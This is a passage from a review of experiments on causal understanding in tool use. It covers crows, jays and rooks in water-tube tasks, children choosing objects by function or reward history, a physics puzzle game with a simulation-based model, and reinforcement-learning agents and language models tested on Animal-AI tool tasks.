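If the crows had only associated large stones with food, they should also use a large stone to find food. Taylor and colleagues tested this by hiding food in one of two identical tubes and placing a large stone in front of it, with a small stone in front of the empty tube. Three crows that had dropped stones in the earlier tasks each got 20 trials. They searched the tube behind the large stone 46% of the time, although large stones had made up 88% of their first 20 drops in the water task. Taylor and colleagues argue that simple associative learning should not depend on whether a link is causal or arbitrary,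 and that the crows must therefore have used causal information.

A second search task, which used tubes of water and sand as the signs, gave less clear results. The crows chose correctly in 56% of searches, compared with 58% of their first 20 drops in the corresponding water task. Only one bird, Laura, showed the expected contrast, choosing correctly 90% of the time in the water task and 55% in the search.

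The search tasks also changed more than the causal link. In the water task, a crow holds the stone and sees the food rise as soon as it lets go. In the search task, the stone is a cue that the crow doesn't need to touch, and the crow makes one choice per trial instead of several. These differences alone could make ordinary reward learning slower.

Experiments with jays support the same conclusion. When the jays chose between a red and a blue tube of woodchips, they did not learn to prefer the rewarded tube. In another arbitrary task, a hidden experimenter moved the food closer each time a jay dropped a stone into the "correct" tube, and according to Miller and colleagues, the jays did come to prefer that tube. Seeing the food approach helped them even when nothing about the tube explained why the food moved. The jays did best when they had both a visible cause and moving food.

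### A connection under the table

The U-tube task was designed to make causal knowledge a disadvantage. Food floats in a middle tube too narrow for stones, with a wider tube on each side. A hidden pipe under the table connects one of the wide tubes to the middle one, so a stone dropped into that tube raises the food, while a stone dropped into the other wide tube does not. Coloured markers distinguish the two wide tubes.

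A bird that repeats whatever brings food closer should solve the U-tube task, and so should one that learns which colour to choose. A bird that expects water to rise only where the stone lands might be too confused to learn. A bird that understood water very well could work out that there must be a pipe. Three jays failed the task. Jelbert and colleagues tested four crows, which chose at chance and did not improve over 20 trials. They suggest that the crows had some causal understanding and that it hindered them.

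The failure is weak evidence for that conclusion, and Jelbert and colleagues list several more mundane explanations. The bird has to watch one tube while dropping stones into another. The tubes stood only 7 cm apart, compared with 30 cm in the other tasks, and the colours were arbitrary. Logan and colleagues moved the tubes apart and gave each wide tube its own narrow one. One of the five crows, Kitty, then passed. Next they removed the colours and uncovered the pipe, so that a bird could see which tube was connected. All five crows failed, including Kitty, and they rarely bent down to look at the pipe. Logan and colleagues conclude that Kitty had probably learned which colour to choose.

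The U-tube results are hard to explain either by causal understanding or by learning from the food's movement. Most crows showed no sign of inferring a pipe, or of using one they could have seen. But the food moved closer whenever a stone went into the connected tube, and a bird that learns from the movement of food should have noticed. The crows could have missed it because it is difficult to watch two places at once, but these experiments did not test that explanation separately.

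### What the drop-by-drop records show

Ghirlanda and Lind (2017), in *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding*, reanalysed 23,928 choices by 36 birds from published experiments. They objected to the usual statistics, which test whether a bird's total number of correct choices over a whole experiment beats chance. A bird can reach a high total by choosing well from the start or by learning along the way. Only good initial choices could be evidence of prior understanding, so Ghirlanda and Lind estimated initial performance and learning separately.

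Ghirlanda and Lind found robust learning in many tasks and an initial preference in a few. Crows, jays and grackles favoured large, sinking and solid objects in the first trial, but rooks did not. Crows preferred water over sand in the first trial in two of three experiments. Ghirlanda and Lind attribute the initial preferences to genetic predisposition or stimulus generalization, in which an animal treats a new object like a similar one that brought a reward. They conclude that these experiments had produced no evidence of causal understanding, and that the birds' apparent failures to understand were also consistent with ordinary reward learning.

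Ghirlanda and Lind pooled the choices within each trial. Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop's Fable paradigm*, looked at single drops instead, because a bird can learn from whether each drop moves the food. They combined data from five articles on 28 rooks, jays and New Caledonian crows. They used at most 63 drops per bird in each task, which was the median, so that the birds with the longest records wouldn't dominate the results.

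They report their results as odds. Odds of 1 mean a bird is equally likely to choose either option, and odds of 5 mean it chooses the better option five times as often as the worse one.

| Task | Birds | Odds of the better choice at the start | Change in odds with each drop | Odds after a better choice | Odds after a worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water or sand | 22 | 0.53 | × 1.04 | 5.00 | 0.67 |
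| Sinking or floating | 18 | 1.23 | × 1.05 | 2.43 | 1.57 |
| Solid or hollow | 11 | 57.02 | × 1.01 | not analysed | not analysed |

The starting odds for the first two tasks did not differ significantly from 1. But when Hennefield and colleagues included every drop instead of only the first 63, they found an initial preference for sinking objects.

The figures for water and sand show how trial and error can look like understanding. After n drops, the odds of choosing water are

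0.53 × 1.04ⁿ.

A typical bird therefore has about a 35% chance of dropping its first stone into the water. The odds of it choosing water pass 1 after about 16 drops and reach 6.3, a probability of about 86%, after 63 drops. In total, it drops about 40 of the 63 stones into the water. That preference would be significant on a standard test, even though the bird began with no preference for water.

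The pattern was the opposite with solid and hollow objects. The birds chose the solid object about 98% of the time from the start (odds of 57), so they had almost no room to improve. An initial preference for solid objects is enough to produce this result. A bird that had some initial preferences and repeated what worked could therefore pass all three tasks without understanding why water rises.

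### Learning from success, and the missing transfer

Hennefield and colleagues rely most on the last two columns of the table. After a drop into water, a bird was much more likely than not to choose water again. After a drop into sand, its next choice did not differ significantly from even odds. They infer that the birds learned from seeing food approach but learned nothing from useless drops, and they find this hard to reconcile with reasoning about volume or displacement.

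But 50:50 odds may be the wrong comparison. Jelbert and colleagues saw crows in the tube-width task keep filling whichever tube they had started with. If birds tend to stay with the same tube, a bird that ignored the results would usually follow one drop into the sand tube with another. Odds of 5 mean birds left the water tube after about 17% of drops, and odds of 0.67 mean they left the sand tube after about 40%. Part of that difference could be a response to failure, but it could also arise because water drops are more common late in the task, when a bird has already learned. Either way, the starting odds are better evidence against prior understanding than the claim that birds ignored their mistakes.

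Hennefield and colleagues also checked whether birds did better in later tasks than in earlier ones. A bird that had learned something general about objects and water should need less practice with each new task. Across ten tasks, the odds of a better choice changed by a factor of 0.81 with each successive task (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.14), which gives no sign of transfer. Hennefield and colleagues suggest that the birds treated each task as a new problem.

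When they left out the tasks that most birds never learned, the estimate changed to 1.43 (interval 0.99 to 2.08), which suggests transfer but just misses significance. The safest reading is that these data do not show transfer between water tasks but don't rule out a moderate amount of it. The tasks also depend on different properties, so knowing that sand doesn't rise may not help much in judging a wire frame.

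### Measuring what a bird likes beforehand

An experimenter can test for initial preferences directly, but the result can depend on the method. Logan and colleagues put meat on and under the solid and hollow objects before the test and recorded which ones the crows touched first. They found no preference. They then gave six crows the same objects with a platform that collapsed under weight. Both kinds weighed the same and worked equally well, yet 95% of the objects the crows dropped were solid. Three of the crows had not yet used the water tube. So the crows had a strong bias in which objects they picked up and dropped, which the first-touch test did not detect.

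The crows chose solid objects 95% of the time in both tasks, although solidity mattered in only one. Their choices in the water tube are therefore no evidence that they took the water into account.

Before the water test, Miller and colleagues measured which objects crows preferred to drop. Five crows could drop sinking or floating objects into an empty tube, and an experimenter released a reward for either. The crows took a sinking object first in 29 of 30 trials. When the choice was between solid and hollow objects, they took a solid one first, also in 29 of 30 trials. The experimenters then rewarded only the floating or hollow objects until the crows dropped those first in five of six trials, before giving them the water tube.

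| Trials | Sinking objects, earlier crows | Sinking objects, retrained crows | Solid objects, earlier crows | Solid objects, retrained crows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 24% | 100% | 47% |
| 1–5 | 71% | 31% | 95% | 52% |
| 1–20 | 85% | 53% | 92% | 69% |
| 1–30 | not run | 61% | not run | 77% |

Reward history affected the crows' first choices. The retrained crows learned to use the objects that worked, but they took much longer than the crows in the earlier studies.

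In a second experiment, Miller and colleagues tested whether crows choose objects by past reward or by function. In training, red cubes that sank always came with a leaking tube, so dropping them never brought the food within reach. Blue balls that floated came with a tube into which the experimenter poured water after each drop, so the food did come within reach. Four crows then chose between the cubes and the balls with an ordinary tube of water. In the first trial, they dropped balls 49 times and cubes three times. The crows could fish out a floating ball and drop it again, which inflates the count for balls, but they still clearly favored the balls. *Exploring the relative contributions of reward-history and functionality information to children's acquisition* concerns the same contrast in children.

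This result shows that the crows either did not already know that floating objects barely raise water or did not use that knowledge. It is weaker evidence that they had no causal model. During training, each crow had dropped balls itself and seen the water rise, so it could reasonably have concluded that dropping balls raises water. To avoid that conclusion, it would have had to notice that the water came from a spout and that the new tube didn't have one.

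Miller and colleagues also argue in the crows' defence that an animal may know which object works but be unable to suppress a response that was recently rewarded. Crows with a weak causal understanding and poor self-control would start badly, as these did, and then recover. In support, they note that the crows learned within 30 trials, while crows typically need more than 100 to learn the trap tube. The two puzzles differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

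Hennefield and colleagues doubt that experimenters can remove a bird's preference by training it before the test. If a bird that likes heavy objects has learned to use a light one, its original preference may return as soon as the task changes. They also see a deeper problem. A bird that understands displacement should succeed in the first trial, but experimenters want birds to start without a preference for the right object. Immediate success therefore looks like bias, and later improvement like trial-and-error learning. Hennefield and colleagues conclude that the water tasks cannot separate causal reasoning from other explanations. Ghirlanda and Lind are more hopeful and suggest changes such as painting solid objects to look less like stones.

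The problem seems less severe when the same bird chooses among the same objects in two tasks, only one of which depends on the property in question. A bird with a fixed preference should choose the same object in both tasks, but one with a causal model should not. The platform and water tube tasks come close to this design. A stronger version would make the hollow object the better choice in the second task, so the bird would have to reverse its first choice.

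### Looking for the right mistakes

Jelbert and colleagues argue that studying when and why animals fail reveals much more about how they think than studying their successes alone. This works best when rival accounts predict different mistakes. Povinelli's thesis is that chimpanzees notice and act on regularities between events without appealing to unobservable things such as force. Taylor sees research on New Caledonian crows as a chance to test how widely this thesis applies. A crow that represents force should drop a heavy object, not a very light one, onto a platform to make it collapse, whereas a crow that has learned only that contact makes the platform collapse might mistakenly try the light one too.

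Two of four crows that had pressed a platform with their beaks went on to drop stones on it. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2011 that one of these two also dropped a small feather into the tube between its first and second successes. This is only an anecdote, but it hints at this mistake, because a crow that understood the stone as a weight should not have bothered with a feather. The crows that later discarded polystyrene had already seen many stones fall into water, so they may have learned to care about weight. A test for this error has to come before such experience.

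The same approach works for other accounts. Jelbert and colleagues suggest that their crows followed the heuristic "objects dropped into water make the water level rise". A bird following that rule should ignore the width of the tube, as their crows did. It should also ignore whether the water starts too low to reach. In the first trial of that task, all four crows dropped at least three blocks into the narrow tube, where the water was too low, but they learned to avoid it within 11 trials.

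If birds depend on seeing the food approach, hiding its movement should leave them choosing at random. This prediction is plausible for the water tube because New Caledonian crows get much worse at pulling up food on a string when they can't see it rise. Hennefield and colleagues point out a difficulty with hiding the food. Birds rarely succeed in the first trial even when they can see everything, so they seem to need some feedback to get started, and that feedback may be all they need. Hiding the food would be most useful with birds that had already learned one task and then faced a new pair of objects, because any success would have to come from what they already knew or preferred.

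## Experiments with people: function, reward history and first attempts

Function and reward history usually favour the same tool, but occasionally they favour different ones. For example, a metal hammer fails if the nail is bent, and an inflatable hammer succeeds if someone has already drilled a large hole. Someone who noticed how each hammer worked would still use the metal one on the next nail, while someone who remembered only the results would use the inflatable one. Loissel, Cheke and Clayton (2018) based an experiment with children on this contrast in *Exploring the relative contributions of reward-history and functionality information to children's acquisition*.

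### Containers that always or never pay out

The experimenters tested 184 children aged 4 to 11, mostly on a version of the water tube. Each child tried to fish a floating token, worth a sticker, out of a container with a magnet on a string. The water started too low, so the child had to raise it by dropping in solid clay objects rather than hollow frames or polystyrene floats, which did not raise it.

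In some containers, the result had nothing to do with the objects.

| Objects | Container | What happened | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | Plain tube or flask | The water rose | Won |
| Hollow or floating | Plain tube or flask | The water stayed low | Not won |
| Solid | Tube with overflow pipes, or tube with the token shut inside a smaller one | The displaced water drained away, or rose without moving the token | Not won |
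| Hollow or floating | Tube that the experimenter topped up with a syringe, or tube with an outer sleeve that the experimenter slid down | The water came closer to the rim because of the experimenter | Won |

Each child went through all four combinations once, with five identical objects each time. The experimenters varied the colours and shapes between groups of children so that a preference for red things or cubes could not produce a consistent result. They also left picture cards on view to remind the children which objects had won a token.

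The children then saw an unfamiliar square container of clear water. For each of six pairs of object types, they picked five objects out of ten to use later. They did not use any until they had chosen from all six pairs, so none of their 30 selections could be based on how the objects worked in the new container.

A child who chooses only by function takes solid objects over useless ones and otherwise has no preference. A child who chooses only by reward history takes whichever objects won a token. The two rules predict the same choice for one pair, and opposite choices when solid objects that lost are paired with useless objects that won. For the other four pairs, only one of the rules predicts a preference.

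### What the children chose

Loissel and colleagues calculated how well each child's choices matched five rules. Four were function alone, reward alone, function with reward as a tie-breaker, and reward with function as a tie-breaker. Under the fifth, "causal link", a child would favour solid objects that were rewarded in a plain container, avoid useless ones that went unrewarded there, and treat objects from the odd containers as uncertain.

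| Age | Function rule better than chance? | Reward rule better than chance? | Children matching the function rule at least 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | no | 2 of 21 |
| 5 | no | yes | 2 of 31 |
| 6 | yes | yes | 2 of 35 |
| 7 | yes | yes | 6 of 34 |
| 8 | yes | no | 3 of 19 |
| 9 | yes | yes | 8 of 19 |
| 10–11 | yes | yes | 9 of 24 |

The influence of function grew with age. From age 8, the two rules that put function first fitted better than the two that put reward first. In the oldest group, function alone fitted better than any other rule.

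The few young children who seemed to follow the function rule perfectly may have been guessing. The rule makes predictions for four pairs. If a child takes all five objects from one pile and picks the pile at random for each pair, the chance of matching all four predictions is 1 in 16. Guessing this way would produce about five perfect matches among the 87 children aged 4 to 6, and there were six. Of the 43 children aged 9 or older, 17 matched the function rule, which is a minority but far more than guessing would produce.

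Loissel and colleagues write that children never significantly used reward history, which seems too strong. A child who chose purely by function would match the reward rule in half of the relevant selections: all five in the pair where the rules agree, none in the pair where they conflict, and about half in the two pairs where function favours neither object. Yet children's selections matched the reward rule more often than chance in five of the seven age groups. Either reward swayed some children, or they trusted an object more after seeing it behave normally in a plain container.

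The design also gave the children little experience of reward. Each child won only one token with each rewarded type of object, after dropping in five objects of that type. Loissel and colleagues note that this is too little experience under most theories of associative learning, although the token did move closer with every drop. They suggest that longer training might lead even older children to choose previously rewarded objects. The crows that preferred previously rewarded floating balls had 30 training trials, and had just been in another experiment where similar useless objects were rewarded. Differences in training may therefore partly explain why the crows and the older children chose differently.

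The older children may also have learned about water displacement at school. Loissel and colleagues reply that such knowledge would produce the "causal link" pattern, which was never the best fit, and that lessons should cause a sudden jump at a certain age instead of a steady rise. The first reply is unconvincing, because a child who had learned in class that solid, sinking things raise water could choose the solid objects every time, which is the function rule. The experiment shows that many older children put function ahead of a recent reward, but it does not show where they learned to recognise function.

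### Two objections to scoring the first trial

Loissel and colleagues accept that a subject's first trial is a useful guide to what the subject already knows, but they raise two objections to scoring only that trial.

If the subject chooses correctly, the experimenter cannot tell how much earlier learning in similar situations contributed. A wrong choice shows only that the subject does not already have the relevant understanding in that context. The subject might acquire it after a little experience, but the experiment ends before that can happen.

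Infants learning to use a rake illustrate both problems, because their early successes were poor evidence of understanding and their later failures did not mean that they were unable to learn. In *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool*, infants got a toy that lay inside the head of the rake, where almost any movement of the rake would bring it closer. They did not quickly transfer this success to toys that lay clear of the rake, and needed another 23 to 35 trials, over four to six sessions, before they succeeded with those at 16 to 20 months old.

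The experiment with the odd containers deals with the second objection by letting children handle the objects first and then withholding all results while they choose. It only partly answers the first objection, because the experimenters controlled what the children saw during the session but not what they had seen in the years before it. An experimenter with a complete record of an agent's training can answer that objection better, if someone searches the record for similar problems.

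Both objections concern what a subject knows. In a harder task, even someone who knows how the objects behave may fail at first.

### A game with one placement per attempt

Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2020), in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, introduced a computer game called Virtual Tools to study how people solve physical problems. The player sees a frozen two-dimensional scene and has to get a red object into a green area. The player chooses one of three tools, which are unfamiliar shapes, and places it somewhere in the scene. Gravity then switches on, and the player can only watch as things fall and collide. After a miss, the player can reset the scene and try again.

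The levels call for different physical ideas, such as launching a ball, propping up a table or tipping over a container. Allen and colleagues recruited 94 people online and gave each person 14 levels, with at least two minutes per level unless they solved it sooner. People solved 81% of levels on average, and the success rate ranged from 31% on the hardest level to 100% on the easiest. They took an average of 4.5 attempts per level.

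The players had already spent at least 30 seconds in a practice scene with no goal and solved two easy levels. *The Tools Challenge*, an earlier and longer account of the experiment by Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, reports that players solved 76% of their first three levels and 86% of their last three. But they did not need fewer attempts as they went on, so they were not learning from earlier levels how to solve new ones sooner.

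In this game, an attempt involves choosing a tool and deciding where to drop it. A player can choose a good tool and fail by dropping it slightly too far to the left. The first attempt therefore tests knowledge of the tool, knowledge of where to put it and precision together.

### Matched levels and the first attempt

Twelve of the 20 levels form six matched pairs whose A and B versions look almost the same. Each pair resembles an intervention on one detail of the scene, and the change always rules out a strategy that works in version A. In Shafts B, a small platform covers a ball that is easy to reach in Shafts A. Launch B lacks a ramp, so the player has to launch the ball by making a tool rotate. In Table B, the goal is on the floor instead of in a container.

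Each player saw only one version of each pair and so could not learn from the other. Allen and colleagues could tell from players' first attempts which version they had seen for Shafts, Prevention, Launch and Table, but not for Falling or Towers. In the first four pairs, then, people had adjusted their plans to a small change before seeing the result of any attempt at that level. In all six pairs, people needed a different number of attempts for the two versions.

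*The Tools Challenge* takes this as a sign that people pay attention to subtle differences instead of using "gross associative strategies". That is reasonable for crude rules, since a player who always dropped the heaviest-looking tool on the ball would do the same thing in both versions. But the analysis shows only that first attempts differed, not that they suited the altered scene better. Some simple rules would also produce a difference. Aiming for the nearest uncovered ball would lead a player to act differently in Shafts B, as would placing tools near the green area in Table B. A test could rule these out by scoring whether each first attempt would have worked in the other version, and by including changes that look just as large but make no physical difference.

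### Sample, simulate, update

To explain how people solve the levels so quickly, Allen and colleagues wrote a program called "Sample, Simulate, Update". It has a physics engine, so it has a built-in causal model that predicts what would happen if a tool were somewhere else.

The program first samples a possible action by picking a tool at random, then a movable object in the scene and a position above or below it. This reflects the assumption that people concentrate on actions likely to affect something.

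It then simulates the action four times. The physics is approximately right, but the program adds random errors to the direction and force of each collision, because people's own predictions of collisions are imprecise. It scores each action by how much difference the tool makes:

score = 1 − (closest distance to the goal with the tool ÷ closest distance with no tool).

For example, suppose the ball would come within 10 cm of the goal if nobody intervened. If it comes within 2, 3, 4 and 7 cm in the four simulations, the average is 4 cm and the score is 0.6. The program tries an action in the game if its score passes a threshold. If it has considered five actions without finding a good enough one, it tries the best so far.

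After each simulation and each real attempt, the program updates its preferences among tools and positions, so it samples more often near those that scored well. After a real attempt, it also simulates the other two tools in the same position. It sometimes samples from its original preferences again, which helps it move away from a poor choice. During a level, it learns only what to do in that level, and its physics engine never changes.

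Allen and colleagues removed each part of the program in turn and compared the results with people's. For each level, they plotted the share of players who had solved it after one attempt, two attempts and so on, and measured the gap between this curve and the program's. A gap of 0 means the curves are identical, and the largest possible gap is 1, so the total for 20 levels ranges from 0 to 20.

| | Average attempts | Levels solved | Total gap from people |
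|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5 | 81% | – |
| Full program | 4.2 | 77% | 2.21 |
| Without updating | 5.4 | 69% | 3.78 |
| Without object-based sampling | 5.6 | 61% | 4.05 |
| Without simulation | 5.2 | 59% | 4.37 |
| Learns physics instead of actions | 5.7 | 65% | 3.88 |
| Random placement | 8.9 | 32% | 8.04 |

Removing any part of the program made it behave less like people. Of the three reduced versions, the one without simulation solved the fewest levels, because it tried actions that had no chance of working. The version without object-based sampling searched in the wrong places, and the version without updating did not build on promising attempts.

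One alternative kept the sampling and simulation but adjusted the physics engine after each failure, for example by revising its estimates of density or friction. It did no better than the version that learned nothing. Allen and colleagues conclude that they don't need to assume people were learning physics during the game. They add that people had little reason to, since the game's physics was roughly realistic and the objects did not vary in hidden properties.

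In a second experiment, with 50 new people and ten new levels, the unaltered program again matched people well. Removing the sampling or the simulation again made the match worse. Removing updating did not make a reliable difference (p = 0.055), so the evidence for updating is weaker.

These comparisons mostly concern how fast people solved levels. When Allen and colleagues looked at exactly which tools people used and where they put them, people varied so much that most versions of the program fitted about equally well. The evidence for mental simulation is therefore indirect. It comes from how difficulty varied across levels, and is less useful for explaining why a particular person made a particular first choice.

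### Knowing the physics and still missing

The full program had a good physics engine but still needed more than four attempts on an average level. This is the clearest evidence that an agent can have a working causal model and still often fail on its first attempt, because we know the program contains one.

*The Tools Challenge* suggests two reasons why people also miss. One is that their predictions are uncertain, so an action that looks promising may fail, and trying it is a good way to find out. The other is that they would recognise the right action if somebody suggested it but never think of it themselves, because there are many possible placements and imagining each one takes effort.

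In Falling A, for example, the player has to tip a ball out of a container. The program quickly finds the easiest way, which is to put a tool underneath the container. Many people instead try to tip the container from above with a hook-shaped tool, and take longer. This is probably because they start with a different idea of what the tool is for, rather than because they know less about physics than a program with noisy collisions.

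How much a miss counts against a causal model depends on the task. Suppose that agents with a causal model solve a difficult level at their first attempt 30% of the time, and agents without one 5% of the time. A success is then six times as likely from an agent with a causal model, while a miss is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, times as likely, which hardly changes the odds. Now suppose that the agent only has to pick one of three objects, and that agents with a causal model are right 90% of the time. An agent that guesses misses two times in three, so a miss is 0.15 times as likely from an agent with a causal model and is strong evidence against having one. A miss is weak evidence when the agent has to search through many actions or place a tool precisely, and a simple choice among a few visible objects avoids much of this problem.

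The number of attempts is also a poor measure of understanding. Allen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Lifelong learning of cognitive styles for physical problem-solving*, gave the game to 145 people, including children aged 5 to 10 and people born with a missing or differently formed arm or hand. Adults solved 85% of levels and children 77%, but on the levels they solved, children took about 11% fewer attempts than adults and spent longer on each one. Their lower number of attempts is unlikely to mean that they understood physics better.

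People with limb differences solved as many levels as other people and took about 16% fewer attempts. They also waited nearly four seconds longer before their first attempt. The study found no reliable difference in the kinds of first attempt the two groups made. Its tentative explanation is that people with limb differences spent the extra time thinking, perhaps out of a habit formed in a world of objects designed for two hands. If so, people with similar knowledge can differ in how often they miss because some prefer to think longer before trying. Experiments that compare first choices should at least record how long each agent took to choose, or how much computation it used.

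A more direct solution is to ask for predictions as well as actions. *Reasoning decline during aging under familiar and unfamiliar physics* adapts the game so that participants only judge whether a tool already in position will get the red object into the green area. Someone who predicts accurately but misses in the original game probably has trouble finding a good action rather than understanding the physics. The two tasks are most informative when the same person does both and the placements they judge include the ones they failed to try.

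## Trained agents in simulated worlds facing tool problems they never met

An experimenter who trains an agent in a simulation can record every training episode and decide in advance what to leave out. Some researchers have used this control much more than others.

### The trap tube on a grid

Wenke, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, turned the trap tube into a computer puzzle. The agent sees the whole world, which is a 12 by 12 grid of coloured cells. Food sits in a tube with walls on two sides, a trap on the third and an exit on the fourth. The agent can't walk through any of these, but the food can pass through the exit. To get the food out, the agent has to take hold of a movable block and use it as a tool. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the food within 50 steps and nothing otherwise.

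Wenke and colleagues altered this puzzle in three ways, named after a scheme that psychologists had proposed for animals' knowledge of traps.

- A perceptual change moves the agent, food, tool, trap and exit, and turns or resizes the tube.
- A structural change gives new colours to the tool, trap, tube, exit and ground.
- A symbolic change swaps the tool's properties with those of another object, so the block that works as a tool might look like a piece of the trap.

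The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Half of them also had a curiosity module, which adds reward when the agent reaches situations it predicted badly. Wenke and colleagues first trained five agents of each kind on a single, unaltered puzzle. All five agents with the curiosity module solved it, after about 102,000 episodes on average, while none of the others solved it in about 256,000. But no agent could solve an altered puzzle unless the random change happened to reproduce the original.

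This collapse is weak evidence about whether such agents can form causal models. The layout never varied in training, so an agent could succeed by memorising one sequence of moves, and nothing rewarded it for learning what an exit does.

In a second experiment, Wenke and colleagues trained new agents on puzzles with all three changes at once, then tested them on every combination of changes. The scores are averages over five training runs, taken at the point in training where the agents did best overall.

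| Changes in the test puzzles | Solved by PPO | Solved by PPO with curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0% | 2% |
| Structural | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| Perceptual and structural | 0% | 0% |
| Perceptual and symbolic | 7% | 29.7% |
| Structural and symbolic | 19.4% | 33.1% |
| All three | 4.4% | 24.4% |

Even on the kind of puzzle they had practised, the better agents failed about three times in four. The scores for the symbolic change are also less impressive than they look, because the swap picks the tool's partner from four kinds of object, including the tool itself. If all four are equally likely, a quarter of these puzzles are unchanged, and an agent that could solve only the original would score 25%.

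Adding a symbolic change to a perceptual one raised the curious agents' success from 2% to 30%. This is unexpected because symbolic knowledge is the most abstract of the three kinds in the psychologists' scheme, so the symbolic puzzles ought to be the hardest. Wenke and colleagues don't explain the result. The reason may be that the swap exchanges positions as well as colours. If the movable block ends up in the wall around the food, the agent can pull it away and walk in without using the exit. If so, the most abstract change made the puzzle physically easier. An experimenter who alters a puzzle should therefore look for the easiest way to solve the new version before deciding what a success means.

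### A choice that looking cannot settle

The structural puzzles have a different problem. The trap and the exit always lie opposite each other, next to the tube. Wenke and colleagues point out that once both have random colours, there may be no way to tell which one the food will pass through without trying. Even an agent with a perfect causal model of the puzzle would push the food the wrong way on half of its first attempts.

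The agents' networks had a memory that lasted through the episode, so the agents could in principle try one side, remember the result and then try the other, but that would be learning during the test. To make the puzzle a fair test of first choices, the experimenter could let the agent watch food pass through a block of the exit's new colour before the puzzle starts.

Wenke and colleagues expect that the same agents might master all these puzzles with enough computing power. They may be right, but the agents would do so by training on the altered puzzles, which would then no longer test transfer.

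### Familiar objects and secret tests

In the Animal-AI project, researchers let developers train their agents on anything they liked but kept the tests secret. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated arena with realistic physics. The agent is a ball that can roll forwards and backwards and turn. It sees through one camera and has to reach green or yellow balls, which stand for food. The arena can hold walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. The agent cannot grip anything, so it can only use a tool by pushing it.

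In 2019, the project ran a competition called the Animal-AI Olympics. Developers received the arena and the full set of objects. According to *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), they knew that the tests would be problems animals can solve and would use only objects available in training. They did not see the tests. The 300 tests each had three slightly different versions, for a total of 900 tasks in ten levels. In the first level, the agent must fetch visible food, and later levels add obstacles, hidden food and periods of darkness. At level 10, called causal reasoning, the agent can get the food only by using a tool with the right physical properties.

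Keeping the tests secret makes prior exposure less likely but doesn't rule it out. A developer who had read about trap tubes could have built one in the arena and trained an agent on it, which the rules allowed. A simulation makes it possible to record an agent's training completely, but the researchers who later analysed the entries had no such record and knew nothing about how the teams had designed their agents. Beyret and colleagues recognised the problem and asked anyone who used the tests after their release to disclose how they had trained their agents.

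A small experiment by Beyret and colleagues shows how much the training record matters. They trained one agent on randomly varied 2 × 2 mazes and another in arenas with scattered walls but no mazes.

| Test | Trained on 2 × 2 mazes | Trained on scattered walls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 maze | 99% | 64% |
| 3 × 3 maze | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled maze | 55% | 53% |
| Circular maze | 41% | 39% |

The first agent seems far better at finding its way through the 2 × 2 mazes, but its advantage almost disappears on the circular maze, which was unlike anything either agent had practised. If Beyret and colleagues had reported only the first row, we could easily have mistaken familiarity with one kind of maze for a general skill.

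The arena also has a colour confound that directly affects tools. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version in which an experimenter can change the size of a movable block but not its colour, which is always grey. Walls can be any colour. An agent might therefore learn "push grey things" rather than which objects move when something hits them, just as an agent in the room with brown sticks might rely on brown. Painting a wall grey would help to separate the two rules, although an agent could still recognise the wall by its brick pattern.

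### Scores on the level that needs a tool

Halfway through the competition, the top four entries scored around 40% across all the tests. They did better at navigation and choosing between rewards than at problems involving planning or hidden objects.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison* compared 30 of the competition's agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10. The children played 40 of the tasks, four from each level, as an online game. They did about as well as the agents at basic navigation and much better on detours and hidden food. Both groups did poorly on the tasks that needed tools.

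The children's result is surprising, because Beyret and colleagues had put human performance on the tests close to 100%. Most ten-year-olds probably understand how to push food with a block. They more likely struggled with moving a ball around a screen to push the block at the right angle within the time limit.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, later gave the same 40 tasks to three language models that accept images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models completed some of the easiest tasks, but the children outperformed them across the levels. No model did better than the ten best competition agents on any level.

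| | Competition agents | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Training in the arena with the same objects | A two-minute video | Written instructions describing the objects |
| Control | One action per time step | One action per time step | At most 30 short scripts per episode |
| Result on the tool level | Poor | Poor | Very low |

These models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how current models would perform. Even for those models, the evidence from level 10 is limited. Each model had 12 trials, with three attempts at each of four tasks. A model with a true success rate of 22% would fail 12 independent trials in a row about 5% of the time, and repeated attempts at the same task aren't fully independent. Mecattaf and colleagues also warn that the test can't reveal differences between groups when they all score close to zero.

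The tasks don't measure first choices. An agent passes if it collects enough reward before time runs out, so it can bump into several blocks, see what happens and still succeed. But the software records the agent's position at every time step, so researchers could find out which object each agent went to first and whether that object could have been used to solve the task.

### Failures that have nothing to do with tools

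Mecattaf and colleagues describe several ways a language model could have failed a task it understood. The model controlled the agent with scripts of commands such as "turn 90 degrees" or "go forward 10 steps", and received one new image after each script finished, so it could miss food it passed while turning halfway round. Often it lined up almost correctly, rolled just past the food and had to turn back, which used up more of its 30 scripts. Children and competition agents could correct their course at every step.

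The written instructions could have helped the models instead. The models were told that grey blocks can move and are heavy, that ramps let the agent climb, and that it can see through some walls but not pass through them. A model that pushed a grey block on its first attempt might have been following these instructions, but it would still have had to work out why pushing that block would bring the food closer.

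Mecattaf and colleagues tried to make the comparison with children fairer by adding a worked example with pictures to the instructions. They tested this only on the first three levels, partly because of the cost and partly because scores on the later levels were already close to zero. The example made no notable difference overall.

Psychologists have made similar mistakes with animals. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe early experiments that suggested dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container and left the reward somewhere out of sight. The dogs failed to find it. Later work showed that the container had distracted them, and other tests now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

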